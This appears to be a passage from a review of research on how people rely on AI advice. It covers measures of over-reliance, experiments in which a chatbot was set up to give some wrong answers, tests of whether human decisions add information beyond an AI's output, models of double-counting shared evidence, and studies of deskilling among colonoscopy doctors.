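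The framework also avoids a contradiction in how researchers interpret reliance. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. Yet researchers who count errors in the usual way often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less. Both can be true if people follow the AI on the wrong cases.

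A low RSR therefore does not prove poor judgment. If the photographs gave no clue to when the AI was wrong, the ideal decision-maker would follow it on all 26 disagreements, because it was right on 20 of them, and her RSR would be 0%. Under the framework, this would not be over-reliance, which means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. Under the definition used elsewhere in this literature, all six wrong labels would count as over-reliance. As with the dermatologist who knowingly deferred, the better definition depends on whether her job is to check the AI.

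Campagner and colleagues object that an ideal level of reliance accounts for following right advice but not for rejecting wrong advice. This criticism is fair if the level is used alone, since it is the same for the dermatologist and both her colleagues, but discrimination loss covers the rejection of wrong advice. A more practical difficulty is estimating how often the AI is right for each kind of case, because real cases differ in more ways than being clear or blurred.

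### Cognitive surrender

In most reliance experiments, people see the AI's advice whether they want it or not. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead gave people a chatbot that they could consult or ignore. Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5.) Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a confident explanation either way.

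In the first experiment, 359 people answered questions in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 had no chatbot, and the other 238 could consult one, which they did on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without the chatbot were right on 45.8% of questions. Those with access to it were right on 71.0% of the questions where it would give the right answer and on 31.5% of those where it would give the wrong one.

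Shaw and Nave take this pattern as a sign of cognitive surrender. Of the cases across their three experiments in which someone consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they count 73% as surrender. In 20%, the person overrode the chatbot and got the right answer, and in the other 7%, the person overrode it but was still wrong.

The 73% probably overstates over-reliance. Shaw and Nave recorded no first opinions, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people most often reach by themselves, so some participants who "surrendered" may have thought of 10 cents before they opened the chat. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% does not have this problem, but it understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot because it includes those who did not. If those who did not consult it were as accurate as the group without a chatbot, people who received a wrong answer were right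 only about 19% of the time. On that assumption, about 60% of those who would have been right alone answered wrongly after consulting the chatbot, which is still a high rate of over-reliance.

At the end of the first experiment, people who had used or could have used the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Their accuracy, averaged over questions with right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher. People who had more questions with wrong advice were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every answer, and their ratings were about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right, but a supervisor who reviewed only the decisions that staff felt unsure about would still miss many of the AI's errors.

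In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per question. The limit lowered accuracy whether participants had right advice, wrong advice or no chatbot, partly because unanswered questions counted as wrong. It had no clear effect on how well people told right advice from wrong.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% among participants without these incentives. They also followed right advice slightly more often. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender without eliminating it. Each participant also answered one question without the chatbot, and those answers make the improvement look less impressive.

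| Accuracy | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Incentives and feedback improved accuracy in every condition, most of all when people worked without the chatbot. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without incentives and about 19 with them. In both groups, accuracy with wrong advice was about 71% or 72% of accuracy without the chatbot. The difference between 12 and 19 may well be due to chance, because each person answered only one question unaided, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm when people had incentives. People with incentives may have overridden the chatbot more often mainly because they were solving more of the puzzles themselves.

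### Advice compared with independent judgments

If people handle advice badly, an organisation could collect their judgments before they see any. Berger and colleagues tested one way to do this, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Berger and colleagues simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. Their ten datasets contain over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests.

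The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.5 points. The gain came from how the two procedures settled disagreements:

| Right final answer after a disagreement | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person, judging independently | 71% | 47% |

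People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their first opinion. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two thirds of its valid corrections. In 100 cases, 34 would be disagreements. At these rates, people who saw the advice would get about 17 or 18 of those 34 right, and the AI would get about 21 right.

On this evidence, a tree of independent judgments is a worse check on the AI than showing people its advice. When the AI was wrong, the tree was right about 12 points less often than advised people, and about 17 points less often than people working alone. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases and the tree used those right answers more often. Following the AI in every disagreement would also have given about 21 right answers out of 34, without needing a second person. However, the tree ensures that a human agrees with every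 decision, which may matter for legal or ethical reasons.

To separate willingness to take advice from the ability to judge it, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The "signal" here is that the AI is right. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that a person follows after disagreeing with it, which is the same as RAIR. The false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that they follow, or 1 − RSR. Then

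d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero and 84% about one standard deviation above it. A d′ of zero means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher d′ means they are better at telling the two apart. They tend to take advice if c is negative and reject it if c is positive.

For the dermatologist with the 100 moles, d′ is about 0.85 and c is about −0.86, so she has some ability to tell right advice from wrong and takes advice very readily. The averages of 34% and 20% in Berger and colleagues' data give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63. These people were worse than she is at telling right advice from wrong and much more reluctant to take advice.

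The best remedy depends on whether the problem is how much advice people accept or how well they tell right advice from wrong. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so people could have matched the AI just by accepting more advice. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and only a large improvement in discrimination would have been enough. Berger and colleagues also examined 16 experimental conditions in which the AI explained its answers or gave other supporting information, and found no clear overall rise in discrimination (d′).

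The 34% and 20% are approximate. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred switching by comparing the groups. They set the switch rate to zero for any case where everyone in the unaided group agreed with the AI, which lowers the averages. In the two colonoscopy datasets, doctors made their diagnoses with AI at least two weeks after their diagnoses without it, and some would have changed their minds in that time anyway.

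Even so, Berger and colleagues found that people gave up a right answer only about 20% of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with an estimate of about 60% for people who consulted a wrong chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Shaw and Nave's participants asked for the advice, which suggests that many were unsure. They also received an explanation designed around a tempting mistake, and had not committed to an answer first. The available data do not show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

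### The Resilience Stress Test

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) turns the change in people's accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong into the Resilience Stress Test, a general test of how people cope when an AI becomes unreliable. One version compares a person's first opinions with their final decisions on those cases. The other follows their performance over time after the AI gets worse. Liu tried the test on public data from five earlier experiments, with 1,074 participants in total.

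The version that follows people over time uses data from a chess experiment. One group received advice that was right 80% of the time for the first 20 rounds and 20% of the time for the last 10. After seeing the advice, these players chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten rounds before the change, 20.8% in the five rounds after it and 32.8% in the final five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop.

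Liu divides performance in each block after the change by performance before it, counts any ratio above 1 as 1, and averages the results. The score here is the average of 0.208/0.696 and 0.328/0.696, or 0.385, so the players kept a little under 40% of their earlier performance. A player who always copied the advice would have scored 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, while one who ignored it throughout would have scored about 1, however badly they played. Liu accepts that ignoring an AI can look like resilience, and recommends also reporting how much people gain from good advice.

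Two other experiments show why. In one, 244 people judged works of art, and in the other, 223 clinicians with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. Each person made 24 judgments, and the AI was wrong on five of them. On those five, the art judges' accuracy fell from 51.2% before the advice to 34.0% after it, while the clinicians' fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. The way the clinicians treated right advice, however, casts doubt on whether their smaller drop reflects better judgment.

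| | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dermatologist with 100 moles (constructed) | 90% | 33% | 123% |
| Berger and colleagues' average | 34% | 80% | 114% |
| Art judges | 31% | 67% | 97% |
| Clinicians judging skin conditions | 10% | 85% | 95% |

The clinicians accepted only 10% of the AI's right corrections and gave up about 15% of their own right answers when the AI was wrong, so they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. The art judges did the same by a smaller margin. Neither group showed any sign of telling good advice from bad, and the clinicians lost less mainly because they rarely changed their minds. These figures are averages of individual percentages, and each person's RSR rests on at most five cases, so such small differences are not evidence that people prefer bad advice. Art judges who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less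 accurate when it was right.

A trip-planning experiment with 258 people shows why first opinions are needed to judge the effect of AI advice on final decisions. When the AI was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, and it was lower on the more complex ones. The accuracy of people's first opinions on the same cases varied in nearly the same way, so the lower final accuracy on complex versions is not evidence that complexity made people more vulnerable to bad advice. Averaged over the six versions, accuracy was 47.3% before the advice and 45.7% after it, so the wrong advice had very little effect.

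In the fifth experiment, 249 people solved logic problems, and some received a tutorial on judging their own performance. Tutorial recipients who had at first misjudged their performance became better at estimating their scores, but their accuracy on problems where the AI was wrong did not measurably improve. The estimated effect was −1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8.9 to 6.0, so the tutorial might have had a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. Liu also examined these datasets while developing the test, so they are more useful for illustrating the test than for confirming it.

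### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review, 20 used participants without expertise in the task, and 7 used a simulated AI. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are an extreme case because psychologists designed them to have tempting wrong answers. The experiments with doctors are closer to real work, but their participants judged photographs and video clips, usually without a patient they could examine or harm by making a mistake.

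Experimenters also decide how often the AI is wrong, and average accuracy depends heavily on that choice. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the questions. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their average accuracy would be about 67%, well above the 45.8% scored by people without a chatbot. By Shaw and Nave's figures, a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time.

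People probably behave differently when an AI's errors are rare than when they are frequent. Someone who has seen an AI succeed a thousand times has less reason to check it than someone who notices that it is often wrong. The ideal decision-maker's behaviour changes too, because following a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases is often the best policy. An over-reliance rate from an experiment with frequent errors may therefore be too low for a workplace where errors are rare. Measuring the rate in the workplace requires either a great many cases or planted errors.

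Recording a first opinion may change what people do, because they may defend the answer they gave and have at least had to think about the case. Researchers sometimes require an answer before showing advice because they want people to think harder. One of the datasets Berger and colleagues used comes from an experiment that studied this effect. Some participants predicted whether a person would be rearrested before seeing a program's prediction, while others saw the program's prediction immediately. Berger and colleagues used only the data from people who predicted first, because they needed unaided judgments for comparison.

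If a hospital's doctors normally see the AI's label together with the scan, a study that asks for their diagnosis first could therefore overstate their RSR. To check, the hospital could give a random selection of scans to some doctors without the label and to others with the label shown from the start, then compare the two groups' accuracy on the scans that the AI got wrong. The difference would measure how much accuracy doctors lose on the AI's errors under their normal working conditions. The hospital could not calculate RAIR or RSR from this comparison, because it would not show which diagnoses each doctor changed.

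## What human decisions add to the AI's output

A hospital that has never recorded its doctors' first opinions can still find out whether their final decisions add anything to the AI's output. It needs the AI's outputs, the doctors' decisions and the eventual outcomes. Suppose an AI gives 200 moles the same score, and 100 of them turn out to be malignant. If a dermatologist called 70 of the malignant moles and 50 of the benign ones "malignant", her decisions partly separate the two groups, which the AI's score does not. If she called 60 of each "malignant", her decisions don't separate them either.

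Added human information is the information about the outcome that a person's decision provides beyond the AI's output and the recorded data. It is the part of what Fügener and colleagues call "unique human knowledge" that is reflected in the person's decisions.

Let Y be the outcome, D the person's decision, and X the AI's output together with the recorded data. If the person adds nothing, then

P(Y | X, D) = P(Y | X)

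or, in the usual notation, Y ⊥ D | X. The outcome and the decision are independent once X is known. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, treat this as a null hypothesis and test it.

The conclusion from rejecting the hypothesis depends on what X contains. If X is all the recorded data, no algorithm trained on those data could capture everything in the person's decisions. If X is only the AI's output, rejection shows only that this AI misses something the person noticed, and a better AI might find it in the same records.

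An expert can have information that an algorithm lacks and still predict less accurately, so comparing accuracy would not answer the question. In a simulation by Alur and colleagues, the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded one and chance. The algorithm makes perfect use of the recorded quantity but has no access to the unrecorded one. The expert sees both, but notices only whether each is above or below zero, and is erratic. The expert's mean squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, and is still 1.92 after the best possible rescaling. The test nevertheless detected the expert's additional information in 94% of simulated datasets.

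### Swapping decisions within pairs

The test has four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases with the same, or nearly the same, X.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two human decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the resulting dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

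If the person knows nothing beyond X, chance determines which case in a pair received which decision, so shuffling decisions within pairs should not change the number of errors on average. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled datasets with fewer errors than the real one, with ties broken at random.

In the four pairs below, both moles in a pair have the same AI score and the same recorded data.

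| Pair | True diagnoses | Dermatologist's decisions | Errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant, benign | malignant, benign | 0 | 2 |
| B | malignant, benign | benign, malignant | 2 | 0 |
| C | malignant, benign | malignant, malignant | 1 | 1 |
| D | benign, benign | malignant, benign | 1 | 1 |

A swap changes the number of errors only if both the diagnoses and the decisions differ within the pair. For yes-or-no decisions, the test therefore compares the number of pairs like A, where the dermatologist got both cases right, with the number of pairs like B, where she got both wrong. If she adds nothing, the two kinds should be about equally common. The result doesn't depend on whether a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, because each of these swaps creates or removes one of each.

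The pairs have to be close. In another simulation, with 500 cases and an expert who had no extra information, Alur and colleagues paired every case, however distant its partner, and got a false positive every time.

### Doctors in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for measures such as blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

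| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Accuracy | Share of serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine of the score's inputs. The doctors had 42 pairs the right way round and 2 the wrong way round, a split that chance would almost never produce. The doctors evidently knew something that the inputs did not contain. For example, the score does not include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, and a doctor can ask about them. A hospital that looked only at this table might miss this and let the score decide.

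The score is a simple sum of points, so doctors could improve on it more easily than on an AI that reads the whole patient record. The definition of a serious case may also have favored the doctors. Patients could count as needing urgent treatment only if they were admitted, so any unnecessary procedure in hospital would make the admission look right. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decided on treatment, which reduces the problem. They also acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

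### College advisers

College advisers make decisions that are meant to affect the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers decided how to help. After cleaning, their data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. For each meeting, advisers had logged which of 20 listed interventions they used, such as correcting a student's timetable.

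The researchers paired students with similar records and swapped the interventions instead of predictions. They tested each intervention for links with good and with bad outcomes, since an adviser who spots a student in trouble and helps may still see that student do worse than average. Five interventions had a significant link:

| Intervention | Outcome | Students who received it did |
|---|---|---|
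| Developing a degree plan | Term grade average of at least 3.5 | better |
| Scheduling an appointment | Term grade average of at least 3.5 | worse |
| Correcting a timetable | Term grade average of at least 3.5 | worse |
| Discussing problems with progress | Term grade average of at least 3.5 | worse |
| Recommending a timetable | Staying enrolled next term | better |

These five interventions made up 67% of everything the advisers did, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". That estimate is generous because it counts every instance of an intervention if the intervention as a whole has a significant link. All five links only just passed the 5% threshold after correction for multiple testing.

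A significant link is also weaker evidence here than in the emergency room. They define an intervention as expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm could not see, and it works better because of that choice. They prove that data on students' records, interventions and outcomes can never establish all three conditions. For instance, a student who already plans to return next term is more likely to ask for a timetable, and that alone would link recommended timetables with staying enrolled.

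The researchers therefore read the advisers' notes, which mentioned things missing from the records, such as money troubles and career plans. One adviser built a timetable around nearby classrooms for a student who could not walk far. But the matching used what the university knew about students when they enrolled and left out their later college grades, so an adviser who simply reacted to last term's grades would seem to be adding information, even though an algorithm could easily have used those grades.

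### From a test to a measure of erosion

Both studies tested a single set of decisions, so neither can show whether people's contribution had declined. An organisation can check this by running the same analysis twice, either on first opinions and final decisions or on decisions from before and after it introduced the AI. It should compare how much people added in each case instead of comparing p-values, because a p-value also depends on the number of decisions analysed.

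A convenient amount comes from the pairs in which the outcomes differ. Subtract the pairs that the person has the wrong way round from those they have the right way round, and divide by the number of pairs. For moles, the result equals the chance that the dermatologist calls a malignant mole "malignant", minus the chance that she says the same of a benign mole with the same AI score and data. At the start of this section, that gap was 70% − 50%, or 20 points. Here is how it might change over 200 pairs, each with one malignant and one benign mole, once she sees the AI's output:

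| | Right way round | Wrong way round | Same decision for both moles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First opinions | 70 | 30 | 100 | 20 points |
| Final decisions | 7 | 3 | 190 | 2 points |

When she gives the two moles in a pair different labels, she is still right 70% of the time, so a hospital that looked only at that percentage would see no change. But she now does this for only a tenth as many pairs. If she copied the AI completely, she would give both moles in every pair the same label, and the gap would be zero.

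Seeing the AI's output does not always reduce what a person adds. After seeing the AI's labels, the dermatologist with the 100 moles and her two colleagues each still disagreed with the AI on four. The AI was wrong on all four of the more discerning colleague's, on two of the dermatologist's, and on none of the less discerning colleague's, compared with 6 of the 26 on which they had first disagreed with it. A hospital should look again whenever the more discerning colleague holds out against the AI. When the less discerning one does, it has slightly more reason to trust the AI. (Four moles are far too few to judge a real person.)

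The hospital can compare decisions before and after the AI's arrival without first opinions, by running the AI on stored cases from earlier years and forming pairs within each period. But staff turnover, a new kind of patient or a change in what doctors write down could also change the gap, so a comparison with a clinic that had no AI would help.

### When the measure misleads

The gap can shrink because the AI has improved. If the hospital adds blood thinners to its risk score, doctors who ask about medication as carefully as ever will add less, since the score already contains part of what they learn. To check for this, the hospital can pair the new cases using the old score and the old set of data. If the gap is then as large as before, the doctors have not changed. The smaller gap with the new score can still help the hospital decide how much of doctors' time to spend on these cases,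 but it is not evidence of lost independence.

A null result may only mean that there were too few cases. Alur and colleagues simulated the most favourable situation, in which every pair can count for or against the expert. With 150 pairs, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an expert who ordered 60% of them correctly. With 25 pairs, the expert had to order 75% correctly for the test to have the same chance. In the real emergency room data, only 44 pairs in 1,000 could count for or against the expert, so getting 150 would take about 6,800 patients. Such pairs become even rarer when experts follow the AI, so the test loses power when it is most needed. Schechtman and colleagues had the same difficulty with interventions that advisers seldom used.

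Many organisations see outcomes for only one of the options. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Among the loans it approved, every decision is "approve", so swapping decisions changes nothing. The bank could have a second loan officer record an opinion that doesn't affect the decision. Her opinions will vary among the approved loans, and the bank will eventually know who repaid. This still leaves out the applicants the first officer refused, for whom human judgment may matter most. The emergency-room study had outcomes for patients who were sent home, but would have missed anyone who later went to a different hospital system.

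Finally, people can add information and still make decisions worse. Suppose an AI underestimates the cost of a warehouse fire by £10,000 because it has no record of the paint stored there. An underwriter who knows about the paint raises the estimate by £40,000, which makes it £30,000 too high. Her adjustment is still informative, and if she often overreacts this much, the insurer would do better to divide her adjustments by four than to ignore them.

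### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also give too much weight to information that they and the AI both have. A doctor notices that a patient has a fever and suspects an infection. An AI given the same temperature chart also suggests an infection, and she becomes more confident, as though it had found separate evidence. Economists use the term correlation neglect for treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same facts.

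*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when seeing an AI's output does harm. In its model, the person and the AI each hold some pieces of evidence from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. The benefit of seeing the AI's output is the most anyone could gain from it, minus a penalty for using it badly.

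Let p, h and a be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the person's background knowledge, their evidence on the case, and the AI's evidence. Alone, the person has an expected squared error of 1/(p + h). A person who sees the AI's output and wrongly treats it as independent has an error of

1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The first term is the error the person would have if the evidence were independent, and the second is the error added by the overlap. Comparing the two errors shows that the AI's output makes the person less accurate if λ is above one half and a is below (2λ − 1)(p + h). This means that the person already has most of the AI's evidence, and the AI is too weak to make up for that.

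Suppose a doctor has ten pieces of evidence and background knowledge worth another ten, so that p = h = 1, and the AI has five pieces, so that a = 0.5.

| The AI's five pieces of evidence | Doctor alone | Doctor who makes the best use of the AI | Doctor who neglects the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared, three new | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| Four shared, one new | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.528 |

If the doctor and the AI share two pieces of evidence, she loses a little of the benefit of seeing its output by neglecting the overlap. If they share four, neglecting it leaves her worse off than if she had not seen the output. But the AI lacks the other six of her ten pieces, and her decisions reflect them, so with enough cases the test would show that she adds information.

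Amin and colleagues also conclude that a strong enough AI will eventually do better alone than with a person who neglects overlap. This follows from their assumption that the person never learns. In the same model, a person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone.

People may also give the AI too little weight, which offsets the double counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds this underweighting to a version of the model for yes-or-no decisions. If someone completely neglects the overlap and gives the AI a fraction β of the weight a rational person would, a weak AI makes them less accurate only when λ is above 1 − β/2. This limit is again one half at full weight and rises to three quarters at half weight. Teaching people to trust the AI more could therefore make them less accurate where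 the overlap is large.

ChatBench, an experiment used to test the model, had online workers answer multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with help. The workers gave the AI only about 28.5% of the rational weight, and at that weight the overlap between their information and the AI's would have to exceed 86% for double counting to do harm. The measured overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and it ranged from close to zero in moral reasoning to about 20% in mathematics. The data also ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely. These estimates rest on workers' stated confidence, which is a crude summary of what someone knows, but they provide no evidence that double counting did harm in this setting. Doctors reading the same scan as an AI would presumably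 overlap with it much more.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that settled disagreements between worker and AI using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's average accuracy on the question. The rule was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the workers' own final answers with GPT-4o, but 1.4 points less accurate with Llama. Unlike the rule, the workers had read the AI's answers, and with Llama, the weaker model, they seem to have gained some accuracy by judging its reasoning.

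A person who understands overlap perfectly may still not know how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that people who know exactly how their errors and the AI's are related can gain from anything the AI adds. If they know only that the AI is somewhat informative, they can be sure of a gain when its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with theirs. When the errors are positively correlated, they can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough, or their own judgment poor enough, to outweigh the correlation.

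Byun and Wilder found that people's errors correlated with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models at 0.963 on a set of forecasting questions and at 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The higher figure probably overstates how alike their judgments were. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who know nothing and answer "50%" to every yes-or-no question have perfectly correlated errors.

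For the social science experiments, a prompt that called for contrarian reasoning turned the correlation negative, to −0.338, and increased the AI's own squared error by about 23%. But combining the AI's predictions with people's gave a squared error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt, so the contrarian prompt made the AI slightly more useful to the people it advised despite making it less accurate alone.

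## Competence when the AI is taken away

A dermatologist can lose much of her ability to diagnose moles without her results at work getting noticeably worse. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of moles, and when she disagrees with it she takes its label nine times out of ten, whether the label is right or wrong. If she would be right on 80% of moles alone, the formula for accuracy with advice gives 89%. If her unaided accuracy falls to 60%, she is still right on 87% with the AI. Only a tenth of the loss shows, because she keeps her own answer in only a tenth of disagreements. Her RAIR and RSR don't change. Measuring added human information doesn't reveal the loss either, since a capable dermatologist who always defers adds as little as one who can no longer do the task.

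Opinions recorded before people see the AI's recommendation come closer to measuring their competence without it, but knowing that they will get help can make people less careful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. To measure what people can do without the AI, an employer needs them to complete whole cases knowing that it won't appear.

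### Choosing the comparison

If a dermatologist scores 90% with the AI and 80% when it is unavailable, the ten-point gap may be what the AI adds rather than a loss of her own skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person who has changed from one who is missing a useful tool. Detecting a change in the person requires comparing their unaided work with their earlier unaided work.

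Even that comparison can mislead, because people and cases change for other reasons. The remedy is a second group that never had the AI:

effect of exposure = (change in unaided accuracy among people who used the AI) − (change among people who never did)

Suppose experienced dermatologists who use an AI go from 80% to 74% in unaided tests, while similar colleagues without it go from 80% to 78%, perhaps because the second test was harder. Exposure to the AI then accounts for four of the six points the first group lost. Now suppose trainees with an AI improve from 60% to 70%, and similar trainees without one improve from 60% to 75%. The trainees with the AI have improved, but by five points less than they would have without it.

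### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

Few studies have measured how well people do their ordinary work after AI is taken away. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one, by Budzyń and colleagues. That study looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

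In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, a processor automatically switched the AI on or off according to the date, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

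| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per hundred colonoscopies, but these growths are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

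The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. The records lacked a reason for the examination for 37% of patients, so the researchers could only partly adjust for this. They also had no comparison group of centres without AI. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

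Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Yet the doctors in their study found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had without it a few months before. Either the doctors' own ability to find adenomas had declined by more than the AI could make up, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They add that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison condition have become worse through using AI on other patients. The second explanation is simpler, and the data do not rule it out.

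The study does not show whether lost skill comes back, because the AI stayed in use on other days throughout the second period and nobody measured what happened once it was gone. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori blur this point in their reply to letters about the study by writing of reduced performance "following AI withdrawal". They are otherwise careful, and say they designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. Some reactions were less cautious. Scimex, a science news service, quoted Omer Ahmad of University College London calling the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

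In one of the letters, which has the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but dispute what it means. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put their attention elsewhere. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for growths might spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or on deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the AI fails. This is a reasonable point about how to use AI, but it is a guess about the Polish results, because the study did not measure what doctors might have been doing better.

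### A trial that removed the AI

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared how 13 Norwegian doctors performed before they had an AI, while they had one, and after it was removed. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three phases and were scored on the share in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

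| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their gain only because three with low detection rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which gave the better doctors more weight in the group's rate of 36.3%. If each of the seven had repeated their rate from the first phase, the group's rate in the last phase would still have been 35.8%.

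Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. Other explanations are possible. The AI did not raise the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so perhaps they paid little attention to it and had little reason to lose skill. Or the Polish result may come from the change in patients.

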